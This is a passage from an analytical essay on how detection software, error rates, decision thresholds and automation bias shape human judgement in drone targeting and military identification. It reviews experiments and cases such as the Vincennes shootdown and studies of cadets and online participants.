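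*Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) attributes the programme's mistakes to the base-rate fallacy, judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the target is. This is a little unfair to the NSA's analysts, who don't appear to have treated 99,000 people as couriers. They looked at the 500 highest scores and found 21 phones that the agency was already monitoring, where chance would have produced fewer than one. But the other 479 could have belonged to anybody, and the top scorer among those who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore was probably an Al Jazeera journalist, whose work could easily involve the same journeys as a courier's.

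Most alerts can be correct even when targets are rare, if the false alarm rate is low enough. Live face recognition cameras used by London's Metropolitan Police gave 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The force's own announcement, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), gives a false alert rate of 0.0003% of more than three million faces. These cameras see faces at street level and compare them with pictures of named people. A drone crew looking for unnamed fighters has neither advantage, so it can't expect a false alarm rate nearly as low.

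### Which error, out of whom

"Error rate" means nothing until somebody says which error it counts and out of whom. The example with ten fighters has five error rates, ranging from 0.1% to 92%, and all of them are correct:

| Error | Out of whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters the classifier missed | 10 fighters | 10% |
| Civilians it flagged | 990 civilians | 10% |
| Civilians it flagged | 108 flagged people | 92% |
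| Fighters it missed | 892 people it didn't flag | 0.1% |
| Both errors together | All 1,000 people | 10% |

Software that never flagged anyone would have an error rate of 1%, which is lower than the rate in the last line. Lavender's reported 10% error rate was a share of the people it had flagged, so it can't be compared with a 10% false alarm rate among civilians.

In 2019, the Metropolitan Police and University of Essex researchers publicly disagreed about how often the force's face recognition was wrong. The force said it made a mistake in one case in 1,000, a figure that Verdict explains was the number of incorrect matches divided by everyone the cameras scanned. The researchers looked only at the matches and could confirm only 8 of 42 with "absolute confidence", Good Morning America reported. The police figure measures how likely a passer-by is to be wrongly matched, but an officer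 deciding whether to stop someone needs to know how often a match is right.

An officer can't tell from the false alarm rate alone how likely an alert is to be right, because systems with the same rate can differ widely in the share of their alerts that are false. Big Brother Watch campaigns against facial recognition, and its *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports on a British Transport Police trial in which cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was wrong. That is a false alarm rate of 0.0003%, the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but only 0.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false, compared with 100% in the trial. One alert is very little evidence, and the cameras may have missed wanted people.

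Comparing false alerts between groups also requires knowing how many people from each group were scanned. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts were of Black people, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, but if a fifth were, it would do so less than once in 10,000 times.

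### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how bad each error is. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give a formula that weights the payoff of each of the four outcomes by its probability. Suppose correct labels cost nothing, a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, as before, and a share *b* of the people in view are fighters. The average cost per person is then

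*b* × miss rate × *M* + (1 − *b*) × false alarm rate × *F*.

Raising the threshold slightly spares a few civilians and misses a few more fighters. At the best threshold, these two effects cancel out, which gives the rule to flag a person only if

*L* > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*F* / *M*),

where *L* is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more common the evidence is among fighters than among civilians. This is the earlier rule *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*) with the base rate written out separately.

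If 10 of 1,000 people are fighters, and missing a fighter is as bad as flagging someone who isn't one, the evidence has to be 99 times more common among fighters than among everyone else to justify flagging a person. The table applies the formula to the same classifier, with a d′ of 2.56. The figures are averages, so they include fractions of people.

| How the crew sees the errors | Fighters flagged, of 10 | Civilians flagged, of 990 | Share of flags that are correct |
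|---|---|---|---|
| A miss is 99 times worse | 9.0 | 99 | 8% |
| A miss is 9 times worse | 6.4 | 13 | 33% |
| Both are equally bad | 3.0 | 1.0 | 74% |
| A false alarm is 9 times worse | 0.9 | 0.04 | 95% |

The top row is the classifier from the original example. Its threshold is best only for a crew that would rather flag 98 civilians than miss one fighter, and few crews seem likely to accept that tradeoff. A crew could still end up using this threshold by accident if engineers chose it on test data in which half of the people were fighters.

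Being right about 90% of each group is not very good when targets are rare. A crew that considers missing a target and flagging a non-target equally bad would make 8 mistakes per 1,000 people at its best threshold, compared with 10 if it didn't use the software and flagged nobody.

Rules of engagement change the threshold by changing how much each error matters or how certain the crew must be. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* describes the purpose of good identification as reducing a commander's uncertainty to a level acceptable under those rules and in the circumstances. A stricter rule therefore causes the crew to miss more fighters, unless the crew also gets better evidence.

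Fear of attack makes a miss seem worse. McClelland's example is the USS Stark, whose crew tracked an Iraqi jet in May 1987 but did not consider it hostile. The jet fired two missiles and killed 37 sailors. McClelland thinks the attack probably made other commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk false alarms. Fourteen months later, the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The explanation is plausible, although two incidents can't prove it. Experiments show that people move their thresholds when the consequences of errors change, but Lynn and colleagues note that people don't easily adapt those thresholds to the actual payoffs.

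In an ambush, a larger share of the people nearby may be fighters, so a lower threshold for classifying someone as a fighter can be reasonable even if the harm from each kind of mistake stays the same. But a frightened crew may greatly overestimate that share.

Poor evidence can also move the threshold. In a shoot/don't-shoot test of military personnel, *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* found that unclear images lowered d′ and made people more inclined to shoot, so they shot more enemies and more friends. The threat of an electric shock made them decide sooner and with less confidence, but didn't change how well they told friend from foe. A shock in a laboratory is a mild threat, so this is weak evidence of how a patrol would cope with an ambush.

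### Adding a human check

The usual answer to false alarms is to have a person check each flag. Suppose the classifier has flagged 9 of 10 fighters and 99 civilians, and the checker is also right about 90% of each group. If the checker's errors are independent of the software's, the checker passes an average of 8.1 fighters and 9.9 civilians. The share of fighters among the people still flagged rises from 8% to 45%, so most of them are still civilians. A second independent checker with the same accuracy would raise the share to 88%, but almost three of the ten fighters would then be missed, including the one the classifier didn't flag.

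A checker who tends to agree with the software helps much less. If he passes 95% of the correct flags and half of the false ones, 8.6 fighters and 49.5 civilians are still flagged, so about 15% of the people still flagged are fighters.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| After an independent check | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| After a check that leans towards the flag | 8.6 | 49.5 | 15% |

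The independent checker's approval multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a fighter by 9, while the agreeable checker's multiplies them by only 95 / 50 = 1.9. But the agreeable checker passes slightly more of the fighters, so a commander who reviewed only the correct flags would think the agreeable checker was the better of the two.

People who check a classifier's flags may rely on them most when the target is hard to see. In *Decision Making Using Automated Estimates in the Classification of Novel Stimuli*, Hoenig and Stephens (2019) found that people relied more on an automated estimate as uncertainty rose.

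Even if the checker never sees the software's verdict, his errors may not be independent of the software's. The 99 flagged civilians are the ones who looked most like fighters to the software, and they may look like fighters to a person for the same reasons. Say 80 of them were carrying shovels that resembled rifles, and the checker mistakes the shovels for rifles half the time. If he also wrongly confirms 10% of the other 19 as fighters, he confirms about 42 civilians along with the 8.1 fighters. Only 16% of the people he confirms are then fighters, which is about as bad as the result with the agreeable checker.

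### Counting the same evidence twice

If operators know that the software used the same evidence they did, they can discount its advice. People often fail to do this, an error known as correlation neglect.

Suppose a crew starts with even odds that a man is hostile. He is holding a long thin object, which multiplies the odds by 4, but an analyst knows that he clears a ditch there every spring, which divides them by 6. The odds are now 4 to 6, or a 40% chance. Then the software flags him because of the object. The crew should stay at 40%, since it has already counted the object. If the crew treats the flag as new evidence and multiplies by 4 again, the odds become 16 to 6, or a 73% chance. The object then outweighs the analyst's knowledge only because the crew has counted it twice.

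*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this mathematically. A human and an AI each see some of the available cues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the human also sees. A person who ignores the overlap adds the AI's evidence to their own as if all of it were new. The next table applies the model to an operator who is right 90% of the time when working alone, gives the AI's evidence full weight and starts from even odds.

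| AI's accuracy alone | Pair's accuracy with 30% overlap | Pair's accuracy with 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| 88% | 93.8% | 90.1% |
| 91% | 94.7% | 90.8% |

With 90% overlap, improving the AI from useless to 75% accurate makes the operator and AI together less accurate. The AI adds a little new evidence, but most of its evidence is what the operator already had, and this now outweighs the cues that only she can see. The AI has to reach about 87% accuracy before the pair is as accurate as the operator was alone. By 91%, the AI is slightly more accurate on its own than with her.

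A perfectly rational operator would never lose accuracy by seeing an informative signal. In an earlier paper from the same group, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) split the effect of advice into the value of the new information and a penalty for using it badly. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger. They also show that making an AI more capable needn't reduce the overlap between its information and the operator's, if it only draws more cues from the same pool. In surveillance, a detector trained on more images may analyze the video better, but it still uses the same video the operator is watching, so a radar track would be more likely to give her new information.

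The loss in the table is only one percentage point. Even with complete overlap, this operator would lose less than one and a half points at full trust. The loss could be much larger only if the operator gave the software's evidence more weight than their own.

Kong and colleagues analysed an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a chatbot's help. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and the data ruled out the possibility that they ignored overlap completely. The measured overlap was small, roughly 7% for one chatbot and 13% for the other.

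In the model, distrust partly protects operators against double counting. If they trusted a detector as little as those workers trusted the chatbots, a weak detector would make them less accurate only when the overlap exceeded about 86%. That much overlap would be implausible for a chatbot answering physics questions, but less so for a detector and an operator looking at the same few pixels.

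## What a machine's suggestion does to human judgement

In the answers Kong and colleagues analysed, online workers gave a chatbot's advice too little weight. People in other experiments gave a machine's advice too much weight, changing correct answers because the machine gave different ones, even though it did so at random. A crew using detection software could make either mistake.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

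Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or its silence, when the available evidence contradicts it. Suppose the software labels the long thin object beside a pickup truck a rifle. The sensor operator can see a blade on the end of it but reports a rifle anyway. This is an error of commission, because the operator acted on wrong advice. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the machine gave no alert. If the software has marked nothing in a patch of scrub, for example, the operator may not search it and may miss a man lying there.

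Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. An operator who has watched the software label ten rocks as people may dismiss the eleventh detection without zooming in, even though this one is a man.

To attribute mistakes that follow bad advice to automation bias, researchers have to show that people had better evidence in front of them or would have done better alone. If the object is two pixels wide and the software is usually right, believing the software is sensible, even though the result will sometimes be wrong. Kahn and colleagues add that bias and aversion are not simply opposites. Someone who over-trusts a machine can't also be averse to it, but people who seldom follow wrong advice may still accept good advice.

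### Combat identification aids

Before drones carried computer vision, researchers were studying how soldiers would use devices meant to prevent friendly fire. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2001) describes two systems that let a gunner send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target. If a signal comes back, the target is a friend. In the title, "misuse" means relying on an aid too much, and "disuse" means relying on it too little.

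As with aircraft transponders, a missing reply is hard to interpret, and its meaning depends on how often friends' equipment fails. Suppose a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, and none of the enemies reply. If 90% of the friends' devices reply, 5 friends don't, and 91% of the people who don't reply are enemies. If only 60% of the devices reply, 20 friends don't, and the share of enemies falls to 71%. Soldiers therefore need to know how reliable the devices are to judge how cautious to be.

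Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested in 2009 whether it helps to tell people how reliable an aid is. They had 24 people use a simulated aid whose reliability varied, and told half of them how reliable it was. To measure reliance, they compared each person's threshold for shooting with and without the aid. The people who were told adjusted their thresholds more appropriately than those who had to work out the reliability for themselves.

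*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a test of a rifle-mounted identification aid that worked either perfectly or 60% of the time. The aid's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets people shot at, and the size of the effect depended on how well they could see. Reliability had no significant effect on how many threats they missed. The published statistics imply a sample of only about 12 people.

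A vision model's reliability is harder to state accurately because it changes with the surroundings. An operator who expected Maven to be as accurate in the Philippines as in Afghanistan would have relied on the software far too much.

### Random advice about friends and enemies

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to worthless advice. They had 135 students in a laboratory and 423 adults online play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

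A robot then gave its own opinion, which agreed with the participant's half the time, regardless of which answer was correct. The participant could change their answer, and then chose whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
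| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online result is worse than guessing, which can happen even with random advice. If someone is right 65% of the time, random advice that disagrees with them will be wrong 65% of the time, so a person who always gave way would be right in only 35% of those disagreements.

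When the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the agreement carried no information. Confidence fell by 8 or 9 points among people who kept their answers when the robot disagreed. An operator in a real crew could therefore report a label with more certainty because the software gave the same one, even if the software was no better than chance.

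UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a press release, reports that accuracy fell from about 70% before the robot's advice to about 50% after it. Those figures cover only the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, people almost always kept their first answers. If first answers were equally accurate in both halves, accuracy over all rounds fell by about 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

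Holbrook and colleagues call the behaviour overtrust, and suggest that participants could have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. This seems a bit unfair. If one person is right 70% of the time and an independent partner is right 80% of the time, they will disagree in 38% of rounds, or four or five out of 12. The robot disagreed in six. Nobody could reliably tell a faulty robot from such a partner in one session without learning the correct answers, which the researchers didn't reveal.

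Deferring to the robot was also logical for anyone who thought it was the better judge. On average, the online participants rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. They were wrong to believe in the robot's skill without evidence. It had told them it was programmed to process such images, but had also warned them that it could be wrong.

The machine's appearance hardly mattered. A humanoid in the room had no more influence than one on a screen. Online, people changed 65% of the answers that a box-shaped machine disagreed with in text, compared with 68% for the humanoid. Of these machines, the one that used text is the most similar to a label on an operator's display.

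The participants were students and online volunteers, not drone crews, who have training and colleagues and can usually replay the video. The task also tested memory rather than image recognition, and Holbrook and colleagues state that they did not intend it to model real target identification. It does resemble drone work in that crews often don't find out whether they were right. The experiment is good evidence that uncertain people defer to a machine they can't check, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to a military unit.

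### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a task in which people could see at least some of the evidence. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France, looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some of the features hidden.

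After most answers, a teammate gave advice that was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answers, and did so in 23% of the rounds with advice. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

The main finding is that people with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They had a 25% chance of doing so, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

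This curve shows how often people changed their minds. Some of those changes were corrections, so it is not a measure of automation bias. An additional analysis looked at people who had scored below 60% in practice. When they changed an answer to match an algorithm's advice, those with little background in AI were right about half the time, and those with a lot were right nearly 70% of the time. This is better evidence than the curve that knowing about AI helps people use its advice well.

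Skill also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Describing the AI teammate as well tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points on average, and had little effect on people who generally distrusted AI. Vague assurances about testing may be less useful than the reliability figure in the experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands.

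However, the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, or 53%, in a task with only two possible answers, so many participants were doing barely better than chance. A person who is guessing loses no accuracy by following advice, even random advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of how much that advice harms their judgement.

### West Point cadets

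Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They measured bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
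|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of all easy AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of rounds with wrong advice (predicted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as the paper counts it | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row understates how often automation bias occurred, because about half of the rounds it covers had correct advice, leaving no wrong advice to follow. The third row's figures come from a statistical model that leaves those rounds out, and they are about twice as high.

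Even the third row includes people whose first answers were already wrong and matched the AI's wrong advice. If first answers in the easy rounds were about as accurate as in practice, civilians gave up a correct answer roughly 35% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and cadets about 11%. This rough estimate makes the cadets' advantage look larger.

The last row, which the paper calls algorithm aversion, probably doesn't measure aversion. According to the paper, the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the number of rounds is close to what we would expect if it covered every round with AI advice. AI advice appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 702 people with five easy rounds each should have had about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice. The paper reports 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 524,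 and the paper reports 516.

The analysis therefore seems to include every easy AI round, whether or not the AI agreed with the person. About 796 of the civilians' rounds would have had correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 718 of those, or 90%, as rejections. In many of those rounds, the person had presumably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues conclude that participants were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, but these figures can't support that. They acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the machine.

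The lower rate of automation bias among cadets looks real, but the reason is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped. The cadets were also much better at the task, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves need advice less. A difference remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. In addition, the civilians took part in 2022, before chatbots made many people familiar with AI errors.

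Cadets sensibly changed their answers more often when the researchers told them the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

Australian officer cadets took almost no notice of text labels like those from vision software in a series of shoot-or-don't-shoot experiments. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and others, describes the experiments, in which each cadet played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon and protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In clips lasting about 20 seconds, a person appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone. The cadet could click to shoot or let the clip end. Some clips had correct labels, some had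 wrong labels and some had none.

In the first round, 54 cadets watched clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. The researchers suspected the footage was too easy, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 cadets. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

| | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
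| Correct decisions, clear footage | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Correct decisions, blurred footage | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

One of the harmless objects was an oddly shaped camera, and many cadets shot the person holding it. When a person wore military clothing and the labels were wrong, the chance of a correct decision was 32% in the clear footage and 20% in the blurred footage, according to the researchers' model. Correct labels did not significantly improve decisions in the clips with this camera.

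Ignoring the labels was still a reasonable policy, because they were wrong as often as they were right. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first error. If the labels had been right 95% of the time, the same policy would have been algorithm aversion, and a single early mistake might have caused it.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in the blurred footage. Twenty-seven cadets made 12 decisions each, which leaves about 108 decisions for each kind of label. With so few, chance alone could produce a gap of about 12 percentage points between two kinds of label. The cadets felt that the labels mattered more when the picture was poor. In the blurred footage, they reported that wrong labels harmed their decisions in 45% of cases.

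The cadets also had plenty of time. Some complained that the clips were too slow, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that cadets might have relied more on the labels if the task had been more urgent.

### Wrong cues in virtual reality

In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), seventeen participants wore virtual-reality headsets that showed the view from a drone, and had 2.5 seconds to classify each object on the ground as a target or a non-target. An aiming mark over the object turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. The researchers had warned participants that the AI was imperfect.

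In dim light, participants were right about 84% of the time on average, but only 43.5% of the time when the AI's cue was wrong. When the researchers simulated teams of eight by taking a majority vote of participants' answers, the teams were right 99% of the time with correct cues but only 42.6% of the time with wrong ones. A vote removes errors if different people make different ones, but here the same cue had misled most of them. Two analysts who both see the software's box before giving an opinion are a similarly poor check on each other.

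When the cue was wrong, even answers that participants gave with very high confidence were right only about 58% of the time, so listening to the most confident operator would not have helped a commander much.

The researchers also recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps. A program that used only these signals, combined from eight people, was right 68% of the time when the cue was wrong. Baker and colleagues infer that people's brains had registered what they saw before they deferred to the machine. The idea is interesting, but it rests on a small sample of 17 people.

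In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), the same group compared an AI that gave its cue instantly with a slower, more accurate one. The last row of the table combines the two rows above it according to how often each AI was right.

| | Instant AI | Delayed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the cue | None | About 0.9 to 1.6 seconds |
| AI's own accuracy | 78% | 90% |
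| Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Participants' overall accuracy | 79.0% | 87.4% |

Participants were about one percentage point more accurate than the instant AI would have been alone, but with the delayed AI they were nearly three points less accurate than if they had copied every cue. Some of this shortfall may come from late answers, which the experiment did not accept, rather than from algorithm aversion.

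Baker and colleagues attribute the difference when the cues were wrong to timing, since a delay gives people a moment to form their own view. That is plausible, but the delayed AI was also more accurate, and the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of accuracy. The delayed AI was wrong about only about 15 of the 150 objects each person saw with it. The 2025 and 2026 papers each describe 17 participants with the same mix of sexes and the same average age, so they probably used the same people and should not count as independent evidence.

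### Correct data that a crew disregarded

The US Navy's 1988 investigation examined how USS Vincennes came to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655. Recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system, showed an aircraft climbing along a commercial air route and sending a civilian transponder code, but people in the ship's combat information centre reported a descending F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had only minutes to decide. The case is the standard example of a crew going wrong by disregarding a machine, and Kahn and colleagues present it that way, but the investigation's account is more complicated.

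The crew seem to have misread or misreported what Aegis displayed rather than distrusted it, probably because they were expecting an attack, so it is a stretch to call this algorithm aversion. A more accurate system would not have helped them much, since the data were already correct. They needed someone to look at the altitude again and contradict the person reading it out.

Patriot air-defence crews had the opposite problem in 2003. Horowitz and Kahn report that failures in the system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe equipment contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and that established practice favoured the automated settings. In such a case the operator may be following orders rather than showing a personal bias. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, and hold an organisation's senior levels responsible when its procedures require more trust in an algorithm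 than its accuracy justifies.

### Why the results differ

In three of the experiments, the advice was no better than chance, yet its effect on people's judgement ranged from very large to undetectable. The experiments differed most in whether people could check the advice.

| Experiment | How often the advice was right | Could people check it? | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 50% | No, the symbol had disappeared | People changed 58% to 67% of answers when it disagreed |
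| Kahn and colleagues, easy rounds | About 50% | Yes, within 10 seconds | Cadets followed 8% of wrong advice, civilians 18% |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 50% of labels | Yes, over about 20 seconds | None that was statistically significant |
| Baker and colleagues (2026) | 78% or 90% | With difficulty, in dim light and 2.5 seconds | Accuracy fell to 50% or 61% when it was wrong |

People who can check advice also get feedback on its reliability. The Australian cadets could see when a label was wrong, and many then stopped trusting the other labels. Holbrook's participants never caught the robot making a mistake, so they had no reason to trust it less.

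People tend to follow a machine's suggestion more often when they are unsure of their own answer. In Holbrook's laboratory experiment, people who changed their answers had reported an initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answers when the robot disagreed. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. This is partly sensible, since advice is most useful to someone who doesn't know the answer, but that person is also least able to notice when the advice is wrong.

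The effect of training is less certain. Both groups of military cadets resisted bad advice fairly well, but they had time and visible evidence, and no experiment compared cadets and civilians on the task that misled Holbrook's participants. Even if cadets do show less automation bias, that would not show that a training course can reduce it.

The effect of high stakes is even harder to study, because nobody in these experiments could kill anyone. Holbrook's pictures of civilians and of drone-strike damage did not stop people from deferring to the robot. The pictures may have influenced which way people changed their answers, since they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. That is mildly reassuring about false alarms, though a frightened patrol that needed protection might show the opposite tendency.

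Automation bias may be strongest when an aid is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. People stop looking for mistakes when they hardly ever find one. A more accurate aid can still reduce the total number of errors. If a detector mislabels 20 objects in 100 and the operator catches half of the mistakes, 10 errors get through. If a better detector mislabels two and the operator catches neither, two get through, even though the operator is just copying the machine.

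The form of the advice also matters. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) distinguish information assistance, such as showing where an enemy is, from decision assistance, which recommends whether to attack. They built a drone simulation for 31 Belgian cadets to compare the two. In earlier research they review, decision assistance tended to help people more than information assistance when the system was right and harm them more when it was wrong. A system that labels a vehicle "hostile" rather than "truck" makes a judgement that would otherwise be left to the operator.

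Errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, remain largely unmeasured. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not detect them, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Holbrook's study could not measure them either, because the robot gave an opinion in every round. Drone crews face the problem all the time, since detection software misses people who are partly hidden or keeping still, and the operator then has no suggestion to question.

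These experiments suggest that the danger of relying too heavily on a machine varies with the kind of label it gives. An operator with a clear picture and a minute to look can usually see whether a box marked "truck" contains a truck. An analyst who receives a name with a high score from a system like Lavender has no picture that would show whether the person is a militant, and may never learn whether the previous score was right. The experiments can't establish whether people relied too heavily on Maven before the strike on the school in Minab, because that depends on what those people saw and checked.

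## How long watches, many feeds and short deadlines affect operators

In most of the experiments on machine advice, people judged one picture at a time and targets were common. A drone crew may watch an empty road for hours, with several videos open, and then have a few minutes to say who has just arrived. These conditions affect people's judgement even without advice from software.

### Attention over a long watch

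People who watch for occasional signals miss more of them as time goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of it in 1948. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, reproduces early results from three laboratories where about 30 signals an hour appeared at a known place on a display. The detection rate fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and in the other two it fell from around 70% to just over 50% within two hours.

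In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline, and so could telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In another early experiment, 30-second pauses every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Researchers still disagree about why observers miss more signals as a watch goes on. Observers may get worse at telling signals from the background, may want more evidence before reporting one, or may stop looking for part of the time. Broadbent and Gregory and Mackworth and Taylor both applied signal detection theory to the problem in 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found that the threshold for reporting a signal had risen, while Mackworth and Taylor found that the ability to tell signals from the background (d′) had fallen.

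Lapses in attention can look like both a loss of sensitivity and a higher threshold for reporting. Suppose an operator flags 90% of fighters and 10% of civilians while she is watching, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.56. If she daydreams for a third of the time and flags nobody then, her overall rates fall to 60% and 6.7%. The d′ calculated from those rates is 1.75, and the threshold is higher, although she judges the people she does look at exactly as before. If a commander told her to report more doubtful cases, she would still miss the fighters who passed while she was daydreaming.

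*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) cites a 32-minute target-finding task with simulated drones in which people became worse at noticing threat warnings. The decline disappeared in a follow-up that let participants destroy each threat with a mouse click. Clicking may have kept them engaged, and a crew watching a quiet road rarely has any such task.

In one experiment, 131 students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. About every two minutes, a still picture arrived showing two to seven tanks, with red squares around those the software had classified as enemy. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly, in their dimensions and gun barrel length. The student had 20 seconds to confirm or reverse the software's recommendation on whether to authorise a strike. The software was right 87% of the time for half of the students and 60% for the rest.

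With the worse software, accuracy stayed steady for about 45 minutes, fell for the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when students could see on the map that the drones had nearly finished their routes. With the better software, the drop was smaller and lasted about half an hour. Both groups let more pictures expire unexamined after the first 45 minutes.

Tired students copied the software less, even when it was right 87% of the time. Wohleber et al. had expected the opposite. They suggest that checking the software's recommendation had become an extra task, which tired students dropped. If so, fatigue can lead to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

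The timing of the fall in accuracy is less certain than the fall itself. Each student saw only seven to nine tank pictures in a quarter of an hour, and accuracy also varied sharply early on in an easier task of counting symbols, so some periods may have had harder pictures. The students were also not trained operators. But a real crew with six hours of its shift left can't count on the burst of effort that raised the students' accuracy at the end.

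### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which simply making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. Observers give up each search sooner, because there is nearly always nothing to find, and they want more evidence before they call something a target.

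Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which a target appeared about half the time with searches in which the same kind of target was rare, most often appearing 2% to 5% of the time. The threshold for reporting a target was much higher when targets were rare, with a standardised difference of 1.8 (psychologists usually call 0.8 large). Sensitivity hardly changed. The small studies reported the biggest shifts, so the true average is probably somewhat lower than 1.8.

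The formula for the best threshold gives a higher value when targets are rare, so raising the threshold for them is rational. It becomes a mistake when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as with a bomb in a suitcase. In a baggage-screening phone game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Players had little practice spotting the rarest items, which may explain some of the gap.

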